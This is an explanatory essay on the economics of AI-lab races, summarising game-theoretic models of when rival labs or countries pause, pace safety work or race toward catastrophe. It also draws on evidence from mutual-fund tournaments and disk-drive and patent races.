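In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players are each ready to deploy a very powerful AI, and whoever deploys first takes the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AI is equally likely to work or to cause a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. A player that deploys can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10, or −460. A player that lets its rival deploy can expect −500. Deploying is better by 40, and it would still be better by 40 if each player lost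 a million in a disaster, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys. If the disaster hurt only the player that deployed, a player that waited would get zero, and neither would deploy.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If the rival's AI had a 60 percent chance of causing the disaster, letting the rival go first would be worth −600, and deploying would be better by 140. In that case, a larger disaster makes the player more eager to deploy.

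All this assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy anyway. If both held back, each would get zero instead of −460, and the size of the disaster would matter a lot. So a shared hazard can slow a race only if one lab's restraint changes what its rival does.

### How far two firms go when each can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a rival that can respond. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is pushing the frontier forward, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no more risk of disaster and both keep earning profits.

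Suppose another month of progress would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of losing them. The firm should continue. If the chance of disaster rises to 4 percent, it should stop, as long as its rival will stop too. In general, a firm continues while

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard of disaster.

The firm counts its own lost profits in full but ignores its rival's losses, both from a disaster and from customers who switch because of the firm's progress.

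Under this rule, the frontier can go no further than the point where the hazard equals the gain from advancing, calculated at each moment as if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival then faces the same comparison and stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to go further.

The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress, so a firm whose rival does advance goes at least that far.

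In one of their examples, progress raises profit by enlarging the market, at a rate of 30 percent per unit of progress, and by winning customers from the rival, which adds another 50 percent when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 20 percent per unit and grows by about half with each further unit. The table shows where the frontier stops under their formulas and the best stopping point for two firms that advance side by side and share the market equally.

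| Stopping point | Units of progress | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms stop at the upper bound. The shared hazard ends the race, but only after a disaster has become likely. The firms go too far because each pursues the 50 percent gain from winning customers, which cancels out when both pursue it.

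Competition does much less damage when profits depend less on relative position. In another of the paper's examples, progress lowers a firm's production costs and the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. The bounds are then 0.51 and 0.59 units, and the chance of disaster is between 23 and 25 percent.

### Slow news and distrust

The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues.

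Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. If we read their numbers as yearly rates, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, and firms discount future profits by 10 percent. The hazard rate is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. If both firms stop, each is worth 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.2 years, but a firm that stops while its rival races forever is worth even less, 0.7 years.

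Racing forever is an equilibrium in this example if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. The limit is this high because the race is almost worthless, so even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping attractive. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the limit falls to seven years.

Faster news rules out an endless race, but the firms may still go too far. Each would like the other to stop first so that it can gain a little ground before stopping too. When news is fast, there is little ground to gain, so the delay is short.

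Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop, whatever the danger. With a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects.
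- Above 17 percent, a rational firm may be willing to stop first. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational firms never stop is below 5 percent.

When the danger is milder, a firm needs more trust in its rival before it will stop first. At a hazard of 0.6, it must see at least a 38 percent chance that the rival will follow, compared with 17 percent at the higher hazard.

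When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement to stop that a large improvement would support. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent, and the hazard is 1 again. If news of a rival's actions takes two and a half years to arrive, both firms can stop at an agreed moment. If it takes one year, they cannot, because each would rather keep advancing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. If it takes half a year, stopping becomes possible again, but one after the other, because the firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

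### When safety work can catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, or pause and start again, instead of stopping for good. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms can advance capabilities. A disaster is possible only while the most capable model is above the safety line, the highest capability level that safety work can handle at that time. A firm is pacing when it keeps its capabilities at this line as the line rises.

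In an example of the model with invented yearly rates, a firm that advances at full speed raises its own profit by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent. Future profits lose 20 percent of their value for each year of delay, and the safety line moves at half of full speed.

If both firms race, their profits grow by 15 percent a year, compared with 7.5 percent if both pace. Racing together therefore gains them 7.5 percent a year. A firm that races alone gains more, because full speed adds 15 percent a year to its own profit growth whatever its rival does. These two gains divide the possible hazards into three regions:

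- **Only racing.** If the hazard beyond the safety line is below 7.5 percent a year, even two firms that could make a binding agreement would prefer to race.
- **Racing or pacing.** Between 7.5 and 15 percent, both firms are better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- **Only pacing.** Above 15 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

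In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, the limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety as a share of full speed, *α* is the effect of a firm's progress on its own profit, and *β* is how much that progress harms its rival's profit. The middle region exists only because of that harm. If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further past the safety line, the same limits apply to an average that reflects the whole race.

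Faster safety work favors pacing because firms gain less by outrunning it. If safety work moved at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 3.75 and 7.5 percent. A hazard of 10 percent a year would then rule out racing, whereas at the slower speed it allows either racing or pacing. Patience also favors pacing when the hazard grows during a race, since patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

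### Why the leader waits and the follower races

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind advances at full speed until it catches up, which adds nothing to the hazard. Meanwhile, the leader keeps to the safety line and lets its lead shrink. Once the firms are level, they pace together.

Suppose the leader in the example is on the safety line, six months of full-speed work ahead of the follower, and the hazard beyond the line is 10 percent a year. If the leader races on, it is worth 6.7 years of its current profit. If it waits, it is worth 7.5 years if the follower slows to match its pace once it catches up, but only 6.4 if the follower keeps racing. Waiting means giving up the lead for a safer future, so the leader will wait only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up.

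A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait, because it has more to give up and would have to wait longer. In the example, a leader more than about a year and a half ahead prefers to race on. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a large lead let the leader take every precaution. Their leader cared only about finishing first, while this one earns more for every step it is ahead.

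Firms that are already far beyond the safety line may not pause either. In the example, two level firms will pause if safety catches up within 13 months, because they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. If safety needs longer, both prefer to race, even though they would have kept pace with safety if they had slowed down earlier.

### Hidden models

Labs usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only some time after the firm builds it. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival can never close. In the example, a firm that hides its work for a year gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress.

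The table applies their formulas to the example. It shows each firm's value in years of current profit, and how long the delay between building and releasing a model can be before pacing stops being an equilibrium.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 8.0 | Pacing impossible |
| 8% | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6 months |
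| 10% | 6.7 | 8.0 | 3 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6 years |
| 16% | 4.8 | 8.0 | No limit |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. But in the version with hidden models, racing is also an equilibrium for every delay and every level of hazard, so firms may still race if they expect their rivals to.

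### What drives three labs to race

These models show when restraint is possible. Gan asks how much faster labs go than they would under a common rule, and why. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. The race covers Gan's whole capability index, from 0 to 1. Unless a disaster ends the race for all three, each lab keeps its existing business, and the first to finish tends to win an additional prize.

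When they race, the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they put 0.06 percent into research and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

A month's delay is useful because safety knowledge grows with time, so the labs reach each dangerous level better prepared. Its cost is different for a lab acting alone than for the three labs together. Gan measures this by how much the total hazard must fall before another month of delay is worth accepting:

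- Under a common rule, the fall must be at least 0.25 percent, which is the value the labs lose by waiting a month for their payoff.
- A lab that acts alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 percent.
- Competition for the prize adds 7.5 points, because a lab that arrives a month later is less likely to win. The total is about 8.3 percent.

How much of the risk the contest explains depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan first removes the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. Making each lab count all the hazard from its own research then lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, the contest accounts for 63 points of the 69-point drop, or 91 percent. If each lab counts all the hazard first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the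 remaining 27 points, or 39 percent.

The order of removal matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs only a third as much reason to speed up, so it responds three times as strongly to the prize. Removing either cause therefore eliminates much of the danger, and Gan attributes most of the reduction to whichever cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

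| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause on average.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their computing power into research, so the speed of the race is an input to the model. No contest strength produces that choice if the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress. Otherwise, waiting would just prolong the danger, and even a common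 rule would not slow the labs.

The 69-month figure is also extreme, because the labs would have to stop almost all capability research to reach it. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

### Partial remedies

Gan finds that restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring.

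Extra safety work also loses part of its effect because labs have more reason to speed up when racing is safer. If every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase their research to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same share for safety. A voluntary accord on safety audits has the same weakness if it leaves labs free to choose their speed.

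In Gan's model, publishing every advance immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all three forward, so each would take into account the full hazard it added. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, which restores some of their reason to race. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model omits.

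### More rivals

In Gan's main calculation, adding labs makes the race faster and more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the hazard at a given research share. The race takes about 28 months with two labs and less than 15 with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 percent. With each additional lab, every lab counts a smaller share of the hazard as its own and has one more rival whose prize it might take. If each new lab instead adds a hazard of its own, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

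*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect the firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win. The players in the deployment example accepted an expected loss of 460 for the same reason.

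Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, the outcome can become safer because firms put part of the increase into safety, while above it the outcome becomes more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in an industry with few.

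The two models differ on how much a single firm can achieve by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with each lab's existing business, and by speeding up if it is small. A firm that wants to lead by example therefore needs to know how large the prize is relative to that business.

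### Danger that remains after a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, only advancing is dangerous, so a firm that stops can enjoy its profits safely, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing models are dangerous until safety catches up. Gan includes both kinds of danger and gives them equal weight in a full-speed race.

If existing models stay dangerous forever, a high level of risk can make firms bolder. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares the gain from advancing with

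increase in the hazard / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose another year of progress would raise profits by 10 percent and permanently raise the yearly hazard by 2 percentage points. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a current hazard of 5 percent, profits would have to rise by 2/15, or 13 percent, to offset the added hazard, so the firm stops. If the current hazard is 20 percent, they would have to rise by only 2/30, or 7 percent, so the firm continues. It already expects to lose its future profits before long, so it has less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It reverses their main result, in which a higher hazard always shortens the race.

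The ability to restart can either prolong a race or help firms hold back. The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* holds only when stopping is permanent, so that a firm can trust a rival that has stopped to stay stopped. If firms can restart, threats to resume could keep a race going beyond that bound. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same threat can let two firms keep pacing, because each knows that if it breaks the arrangement, the other will start racing.

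That threat works only if a firm can respond before its rival has gained too much, and the time available may shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power, so if it resumes after two years, it needs less than six. As this time shrinks, the countries have to watch each other more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost of watching exceeds the benefit of the agreement after about 19 months.

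Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. These figures also rest on illustrative assumptions, but they suggest that waiting has two opposing effects. A longer pause gives safety work more time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but computing power also grows in that time, which makes the pause easier to break. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation extends to about 25 months, because each gains more from the agreement and is less tempted to cheat.

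## Do fund managers who are behind take bigger risks?

A mutual fund pools savers' money, which a manager invests in shares or other assets. The financial press ranks similar funds at the end of each calendar year, so their managers compete in a tournament with a known deadline. Researchers can measure how much risk a manager takes from the fund's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) and often from lists of its holdings. Hundreds of funds repeat the contest every year, so it is a better test of the theory of leads than a race that happens only once.

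Fund managers compete for the money that savers move into last year's best funds. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that new money enlarged the top 5 percent of American share funds by nearly 12 percent in the following year. If a company charges 0.5 percent a year on a $1 billion fund, that growth adds nearly $600,000 to its annual income.

Funds at the bottom had less to lose from taking risks. In strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, the finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks wrote that winning funds grew while losing funds stayed about the same size. Managers' pay also rewarded winning more than it penalized losing. A typical bonus was a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter, half a year's for the next quarter and nothing below the median. A manager heading for a finish just below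 the median would get no bonus anyway, so had little to lose from a gamble unless it went badly enough to cost them their job.

### The half-year comparison

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, used data on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 to test whether managers respond to these incentives. For each fund in each year, they divided volatility after midyear by volatility before it. A fund whose volatility rose from 16 to 20 percent would have a ratio of 1.25.

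They then sorted the funds into four groups, according to whether each fund's return so far and its volatility ratio were above or below the median. If rank had no effect on risk, each group would hold about a quarter of the funds. Instead, trailing funds were more likely than leading funds to have a high ratio, and this tendency grew stronger over time.

The grid counts funds, so it does not measure how much risk they added. A later study with a similar grid, described below, found differences of a few percentage points per cell. The grid also cannot show which group changed its behavior, because trailing funds would have relatively high ratios even if they did nothing while the leaders cut their risk.

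Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how the reward, new money, depended on a fund's return between 1982 and 1992. They found that the relationship was not a straight line. A fund gains on average from an even gamble where the reward for moving up is larger than the penalty for moving down. Suppose a fund can expect to grow by 4 percent if it keeps its current position, by 12 percent if it finishes one group higher and by 2 percent if it finishes one group lower. An even chance of moving up or down raises its expected growth to 7 percent, so the fund should gamble even if it is already ahead of most others.

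Chevalier and Ellison compared funds' holdings in September and December and found that risk changed as these incentives predicted. *The effect of holdings data frequency on conclusions about mutual fund management* (Elton, Gruber and colleagues, 2009) summarizes their finding that funds slightly behind the market raised their risk and funds slightly ahead lowered it. But funds far ahead also raised their risk, perhaps to reach the very top of the rankings, and funds far behind lowered theirs, perhaps to avoid being among the worst.

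### What better data showed

Brown and colleagues measured volatility from monthly returns, so they had only seven observations before the dividing point and five after it. With so few, the ratio for a single fund will typically be wrong by about 50 percent, compared with about 9 percent with daily returns. Averaging over hundreds of funds largely removes random errors but not bias. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that the tendency of trailing funds to raise their risk disappeared in daily data. Busse traced the difference to a bias in the monthly figures, which arises because one day's return is correlated with the next day's.

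Elton and colleagues used the monthly holdings of 215 funds from 1994 to 2005 and found the reverse of the original result. Funds with high returns in the first seven months raised their risk, and funds with low returns reduced it. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000 poor performers took more risk late in the year, but afterward they did not, and that risk-shifting weakened when the reward for top performance became less steep. Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, found no consistent tournament behavior among British funds between 1989 and 2003.

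Some of this disagreement may come from a statistical illusion. Suppose all funds normally have a volatility of 15 percent, but in the first half of one year some happen to be at 20 and others at 10. If the market rises, the riskier funds will tend to gain more, so they will make up most of the leaders. When volatility returns to normal in the second half, the leaders will seem to have become more cautious and the trailing funds bolder, although no manager reacted to the rankings. If the market falls in the first half, the riskier funds will mostly be behind, so the trailing funds will seem to have become more cautious and the leaders bolder.

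Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, called this a "sorting bias". After correcting for it, he found that trailing managers did raise their risk in the second half of the year, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half. His result restores the original finding, but the question remains open.

Chen and colleagues reached a different answer using daily returns for 58,419 fund-years (one fund observed for one year) from 1999 to 2022. They compared each end of the ranking with the middle, so they could tell which end changed. Funds in the top fifth at midyear cut their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle, and funds in the bottom fifth cut theirs by 0.34 points more. Both differences are small compared with the average volatility of 20 percent.

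Leading funds behaved very differently depending on the size of their lead. Funds in the top fifth but outside the top tenth hardly changed their risk relative to the middle, while those in the top 5 percent cut it by 1.9 points, or by 2.3 points when only December counted as the final stretch. This fits the theory for contests with many rivals, in which a small lead is no reason for caution. But the same theory predicts that trailing funds will take as much risk as they can, and within the bottom group, the funds furthest behind cut their risk the most. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds may have feared losing their jobs.

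### Why a leader might hold the riskier portfolio

Even if leaders take more risk, they may be competing for rank. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, modeled many managers who each choose between a volatile stock and a safe bond with the same average return. The managers cannot borrow or bet against either asset. New money depends on how far a fund finishes above or below the industry average, and each further step above the average attracts more money than the last. Managers who are indifferent to risk therefore want to finish as far from the average as possible, in either direction.

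An example with invented numbers shows which funds end up with the stock. Every fund starts the year at 100. By midyear, 40 percent of them are at 115 and the rest are at 90, so the average is still 100. The stock will then gain or lose 20 percent, with equal odds. If the leaders put all their money in the stock and the others hold the bond, the average fund has 46 in the stock, so the industry average will rise or fall by 9.2.

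| Fund | Movement relative to the average if it holds the stock | If it holds the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, at 115 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Trailing fund, at 90 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

A leader has more money to put into the stock, so the stock moves it further from the average than the bond does. A trailing fund would move almost in step with the industry if it held the stock, and would get slightly further away by holding the bond. A fund does best in the stock if its midyear value is at least twice the average amount that funds have invested in the stock, which is 92 here. It is an equilibrium for leaders to hold the stock and trailing funds to hold the bond, because neither group gains by switching. The reverse is not an equilibrium, because the leaders would want to move into the stock.

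The trailing fund in this example is gambling by holding the safest asset. If the stock falls, the fund gains on every rival that owned it. Low volatility is therefore poor evidence that a manager is cautious, because the risk that matters in a tournament is how much a fund differs from its rivals. Basak and Makarov point out that Busse and others took higher risk among leading funds as evidence against tournament behavior, although tournament behavior can also cause it.

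In the model, rank has almost no effect on the choices of managers who dislike risk strongly enough. If these managers can also borrow and bet against assets, the leaders may even choose less volatile portfolios. The model also doesn't explain why the pattern reversed from one year to the next in the data.

### When keeping the job matters more than the bonus

Suppose a gamble raises a trailing manager's chance of a bonus worth one year's salary by 10 percentage points and the chance of dismissal by 5. If a dismissed manager soon finds another job and loses only one year's salary, the expected gain is 10% of a year's salary and the expected loss is 5%. If jobs are scarce and dismissal costs three years' salary, the expected loss rises to 15%, and the manager should avoid the gamble. A lab faces the same comparison when an accident would leave it worse off than losing the race.

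In *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* (2008), Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele argued that the balance between these two motives depends on the stock market. In a rising market, savers put a lot of new money into funds, so a top rank pays well, and dismissed managers could find work at newly opened funds. In a falling market, even top-ranked funds attract little new money, while companies close weak funds and lay off their managers. They therefore predicted that trailing managers would raise their risk relative to leaders in rising markets and lower it in falling ones.

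Their data cover 18,924 fund-years of American stock funds from 1980 to 2003. To separate managers' decisions from changes in the stocks themselves, they calculated how much each manager intended to change the fund's risk. They worked out how volatile the fund's holdings from the second half of the year would have been with the stock returns of the first half, then subtracted the fund's actual volatility in the first half. This measure rises when a manager sells a steady stock to buy an erratic one, but not when the fund's existing stocks merely become more erratic.

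The market fell in the first half of seven of the 24 years: 1982, 1984, 1992, 1994, 2000, 2001 and 2002. The table shows the share of managers above and below the midyear median who raised their risk by more than the typical manager in their category, calculated from Kempf and colleagues' counts. The last column gives their estimate of how the change in volatility depended on rank, where rank runs from 0 for the worst fund in a category to 1 for the best.

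| Market in the first half | Trailing managers with a large increase | Leading managers with a large increase | Effect of rank on the change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (17 years) | 55% | 45% | −0.009 |
| Falling (7 years) | 41% | 58% | +0.016 |
| All years | 50% | 49% | 0.000 |

In rising years, the worst fund raised its volatility by 0.9 percentage points more than the best fund, but in falling years the best fund raised its volatility by 1.6 points more than the worst. Average volatility in the first half was 15.2 percent, so the differences are about 6 and 11 percent of a typical fund's risk. When Kempf and colleagues combined all the years, the two effects canceled out and rank seemed not to matter.

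This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Brown and colleagues found no difference between trailing and leading funds from 1980 to 1985, but a clear one from 1986 to 1991. The market fell in the first half of two of the earlier six years and in none of the later six.

The effect of rank was also statistically significant with the predicted sign in 17 of the 24 individual years, and significant with the wrong sign only in 1988. The effect tended to be stronger when the market moved more. The coefficient on rank was +0.033 in 2002, when the market had lost 12 percent by midyear, and −0.030 in 1991, when it had gained 16 percent. On average, the coefficient was about 0.01 lower for each additional 10 percentage points of market return, and market returns accounted for about half of the coefficient's variation across years.

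Limits on risk had a separate effect. When a fund turned out to be more volatile than its manager had intended, the manager cut its planned risk by about 0.13 points for each point of excess. Managers did not respond when volatility was lower than intended, which is what one would expect if they faced upper limits but no lower ones. Allowing for this did not change the main results.

### Is a falling market a fair measure of fear?

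Kempf and colleagues used the market's return as a stand-in for each manager's risk of dismissal, which they did not observe. This was reasonable because Chevalier and Ellison had found that managers lost their jobs more often after falling markets. Kempf and colleagues say this was also true in their sample, but they do not publish the test.

A falling market also shrinks the prize, because savers invest less, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from fear and how much from the smaller prize. But a smaller prize could at most remove a trailing manager's reason to gamble, which would bring the effect of rank to zero. Something else must explain why trailing managers reduce their risk relative to leaders, and fear of dismissal is a natural explanation.

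Sorting bias could also explain the two signs that Kempf and colleagues found. If riskier funds tend to lead in rising markets and trail in falling ones, a return to normal risk would produce the same pattern. Their measure removes part of this bias because it ignores changes in the volatility of individual stocks, but it still captures the tendency of managers with unusually risky portfolios to trade back toward their usual level. When Kempf and colleagues controlled for each fund's risk in the first half of the year, the coefficients barely changed, at about −0.007 and +0.015. Schwarz's finding that market conditions made no difference after his correction still counts against their explanation.

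The sample also includes few falling markets. The slump of 2000 to 2002 supplied 69 percent of the fund-years in the falling group, so anything else unusual about those three years could have influenced the result. In 1982, 1984 and 1992 the market was down at midyear but finished the year higher. Managers could not have known that in July, so these years are still a fair test of how their fears at the time affected them. The effect of rank was positive in all three years, though close to zero in 1984.

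Comparing younger and older managers offers a more direct test. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs if their fund's risk differed from that of similar funds. Younger managers also invested more like their peers and took less of the risk that comes from picking unusual stocks. This evidence supports the idea that fear of dismissal restrains gambling, and it does not depend on the state of the market.

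Kempf and colleagues' own comparison is less supportive. In rising markets, managers with long careers responded to their rank only about half as strongly as newer managers. In falling markets, when fear of losing their jobs should matter most, the two groups behaved alike. Kempf and colleagues suggest that experienced managers also want to keep their jobs. That is plausible, but the result is no evidence that the managers with the most to fear were the most careful.

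A manager who expects to be dismissed anyway may gamble on a recovery, as the owners of a failing company might. Kempf and colleagues doubt that many managers do this, because a disastrous final result could also prevent them from finding another job. However, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a U-shaped pattern, in which the worst and best performers take more risk than those in between, and identifies the risk of dismissal as its main cause. Chen and colleagues, and Chevalier and Ellison, instead found that managers who are far behind take less risk, so the evidence on these managers is mixed.

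### From funds to companies

Like fund managers, the leaders of a company racing toward a capability threshold care about both the prize and their own future. The fund studies suggest that a trailing company's willingness to gamble will depend on what happens to its leaders if the gamble fails and on how much funding is available. When investors are eager, leaders have more reason to gamble, because first place brings more funding and those who fail can easily start again. When funding is scarce, the same leaders may protect what they have, as long as the company can survive by being cautious.

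That last condition weakens the comparison. A dismissed fund manager still has a career, and the fund's savers can move their money elsewhere. A company about to run out of money may gamble for resurrection, so a downturn could make it bolder. The fund data don't show which response is more common among companies, because the studies follow managers who invest other people's money at a firm that usually stays in business after they leave.

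A fund can also change its level of risk quickly. A manager who falls behind in October can buy riskier shares or futures within a day, and sell them if they do well. A lab that puts half its computing power into an unproven training method commits itself for months. It has to decide while its position is still uncertain, and it cannot become cautious as soon as it takes the lead. A lab would find it much harder to make the late-year adjustments that Chen and colleagues found among leading funds.

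The prizes differ too. Many funds can finish in the top fifth and attract new money, and another tournament begins each January. A trailing lab has more reason to gamble than a trailing fund because only a handful of labs are racing for one large prize. The small effects in the fund data are therefore a poor guide to how strongly labs would respond.

Finally, a fund's gamble harms few outsiders. Huang, Sialm and Zhang found in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* that funds that increased their risk performed worse than funds that kept it stable, so their own investors bore the cost. Fear of dismissal restrains gambles but might not restrain shortcuts, because it would work only if the resulting accident were likely to become known while the same manager was still in charge.

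## What do patent races and races to publish show?

Companies that develop technology are a closer comparison for AI labs than fund managers are. Makers of hard disk drives raced for decades to store more data on the same area of disk. A firm innovated when it brought out a denser drive.

### Leaders and followers in disk drives

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and where many new firms were entering the market. Rivalry between particular firms probably matters less in both situations, which suggests that the trailing firms innovated more in response to their rivals.

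*Is AI like disk drives*, a question on an online forum, gives the usual explanation. A leader that improves its drive mostly keeps its existing customers, while a follower that overtakes the leader wins new ones. Suppose the leader earns 60 a year and a follower earns 20. A better drive would raise the leader's income to 70, a gain of 10. If the follower developed it first, the follower's income would rise to 60, a gain of 40.

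But if the leader expects a rival to overtake it and cut its income to 20, a better drive is worth 50 to the leader (70 instead of 20), so it has more reason to innovate than the follower. There is little evidence, though, that leaders usually act on this motive. The survey *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* (Gilbert, 2006) concluded that established firms do not generally invest in ways that keep rivals out. Among German firms, for example, new entrants invested more in research than established firms did, while established firms spent more on licenses for other companies' technology, which is safer than funding research.

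A leader that moves slowly isn't necessarily cautious. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied why established disk-drive makers innovated later than new entrants between 1981 and 1998. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate first, but a new drive would have taken sales from their old ones. This loss explained at least 51 percent of the delay, which an outside observer might have mistaken for a dislike of risk.

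Leaders may behave differently when the prize is a patent, which stops rivals from using the invention, rather than a denser drive, which only gives them a new target. The patent office keeps applications secret for a while, so two companies can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes how Jeffrey Kuhn and a colleague used such cases to identify real patent races. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that this work showed the winners innovated more afterward, and that their later inventions were more likely to be related to the original patent.

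The stage of the technology may matter too. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* used the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997 to test a model of racing. Leaders kept their lead in mature generations of drives. Small firms sold their own products when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed their innovations once a generation was mature.

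### Followers who survived

*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, which covers the disk-drive industry from 1965 to 1998, confirmed that the leaders in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than the firms right behind them. But many firms stayed in business without ever leading, and those further back lasted longer than expected in a winner-take-all race, which should drive out the losers. How firms positioned themselves in the market did not explain this well.

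The study found that storage density grew in a way close to random proportional growth, in which each firm improves by a random percentage regardless of its current level. Suppose every firm's density rises by either 20 or 60 percent a year, with equal odds. A follower at 80 would then overtake a leader at 100 a quarter of the time, when the follower reaches 128 and the leader reaches only 120. A follower in such an industry has less reason to gamble desperately, because it can survive and wait for a good year that could put it ahead.

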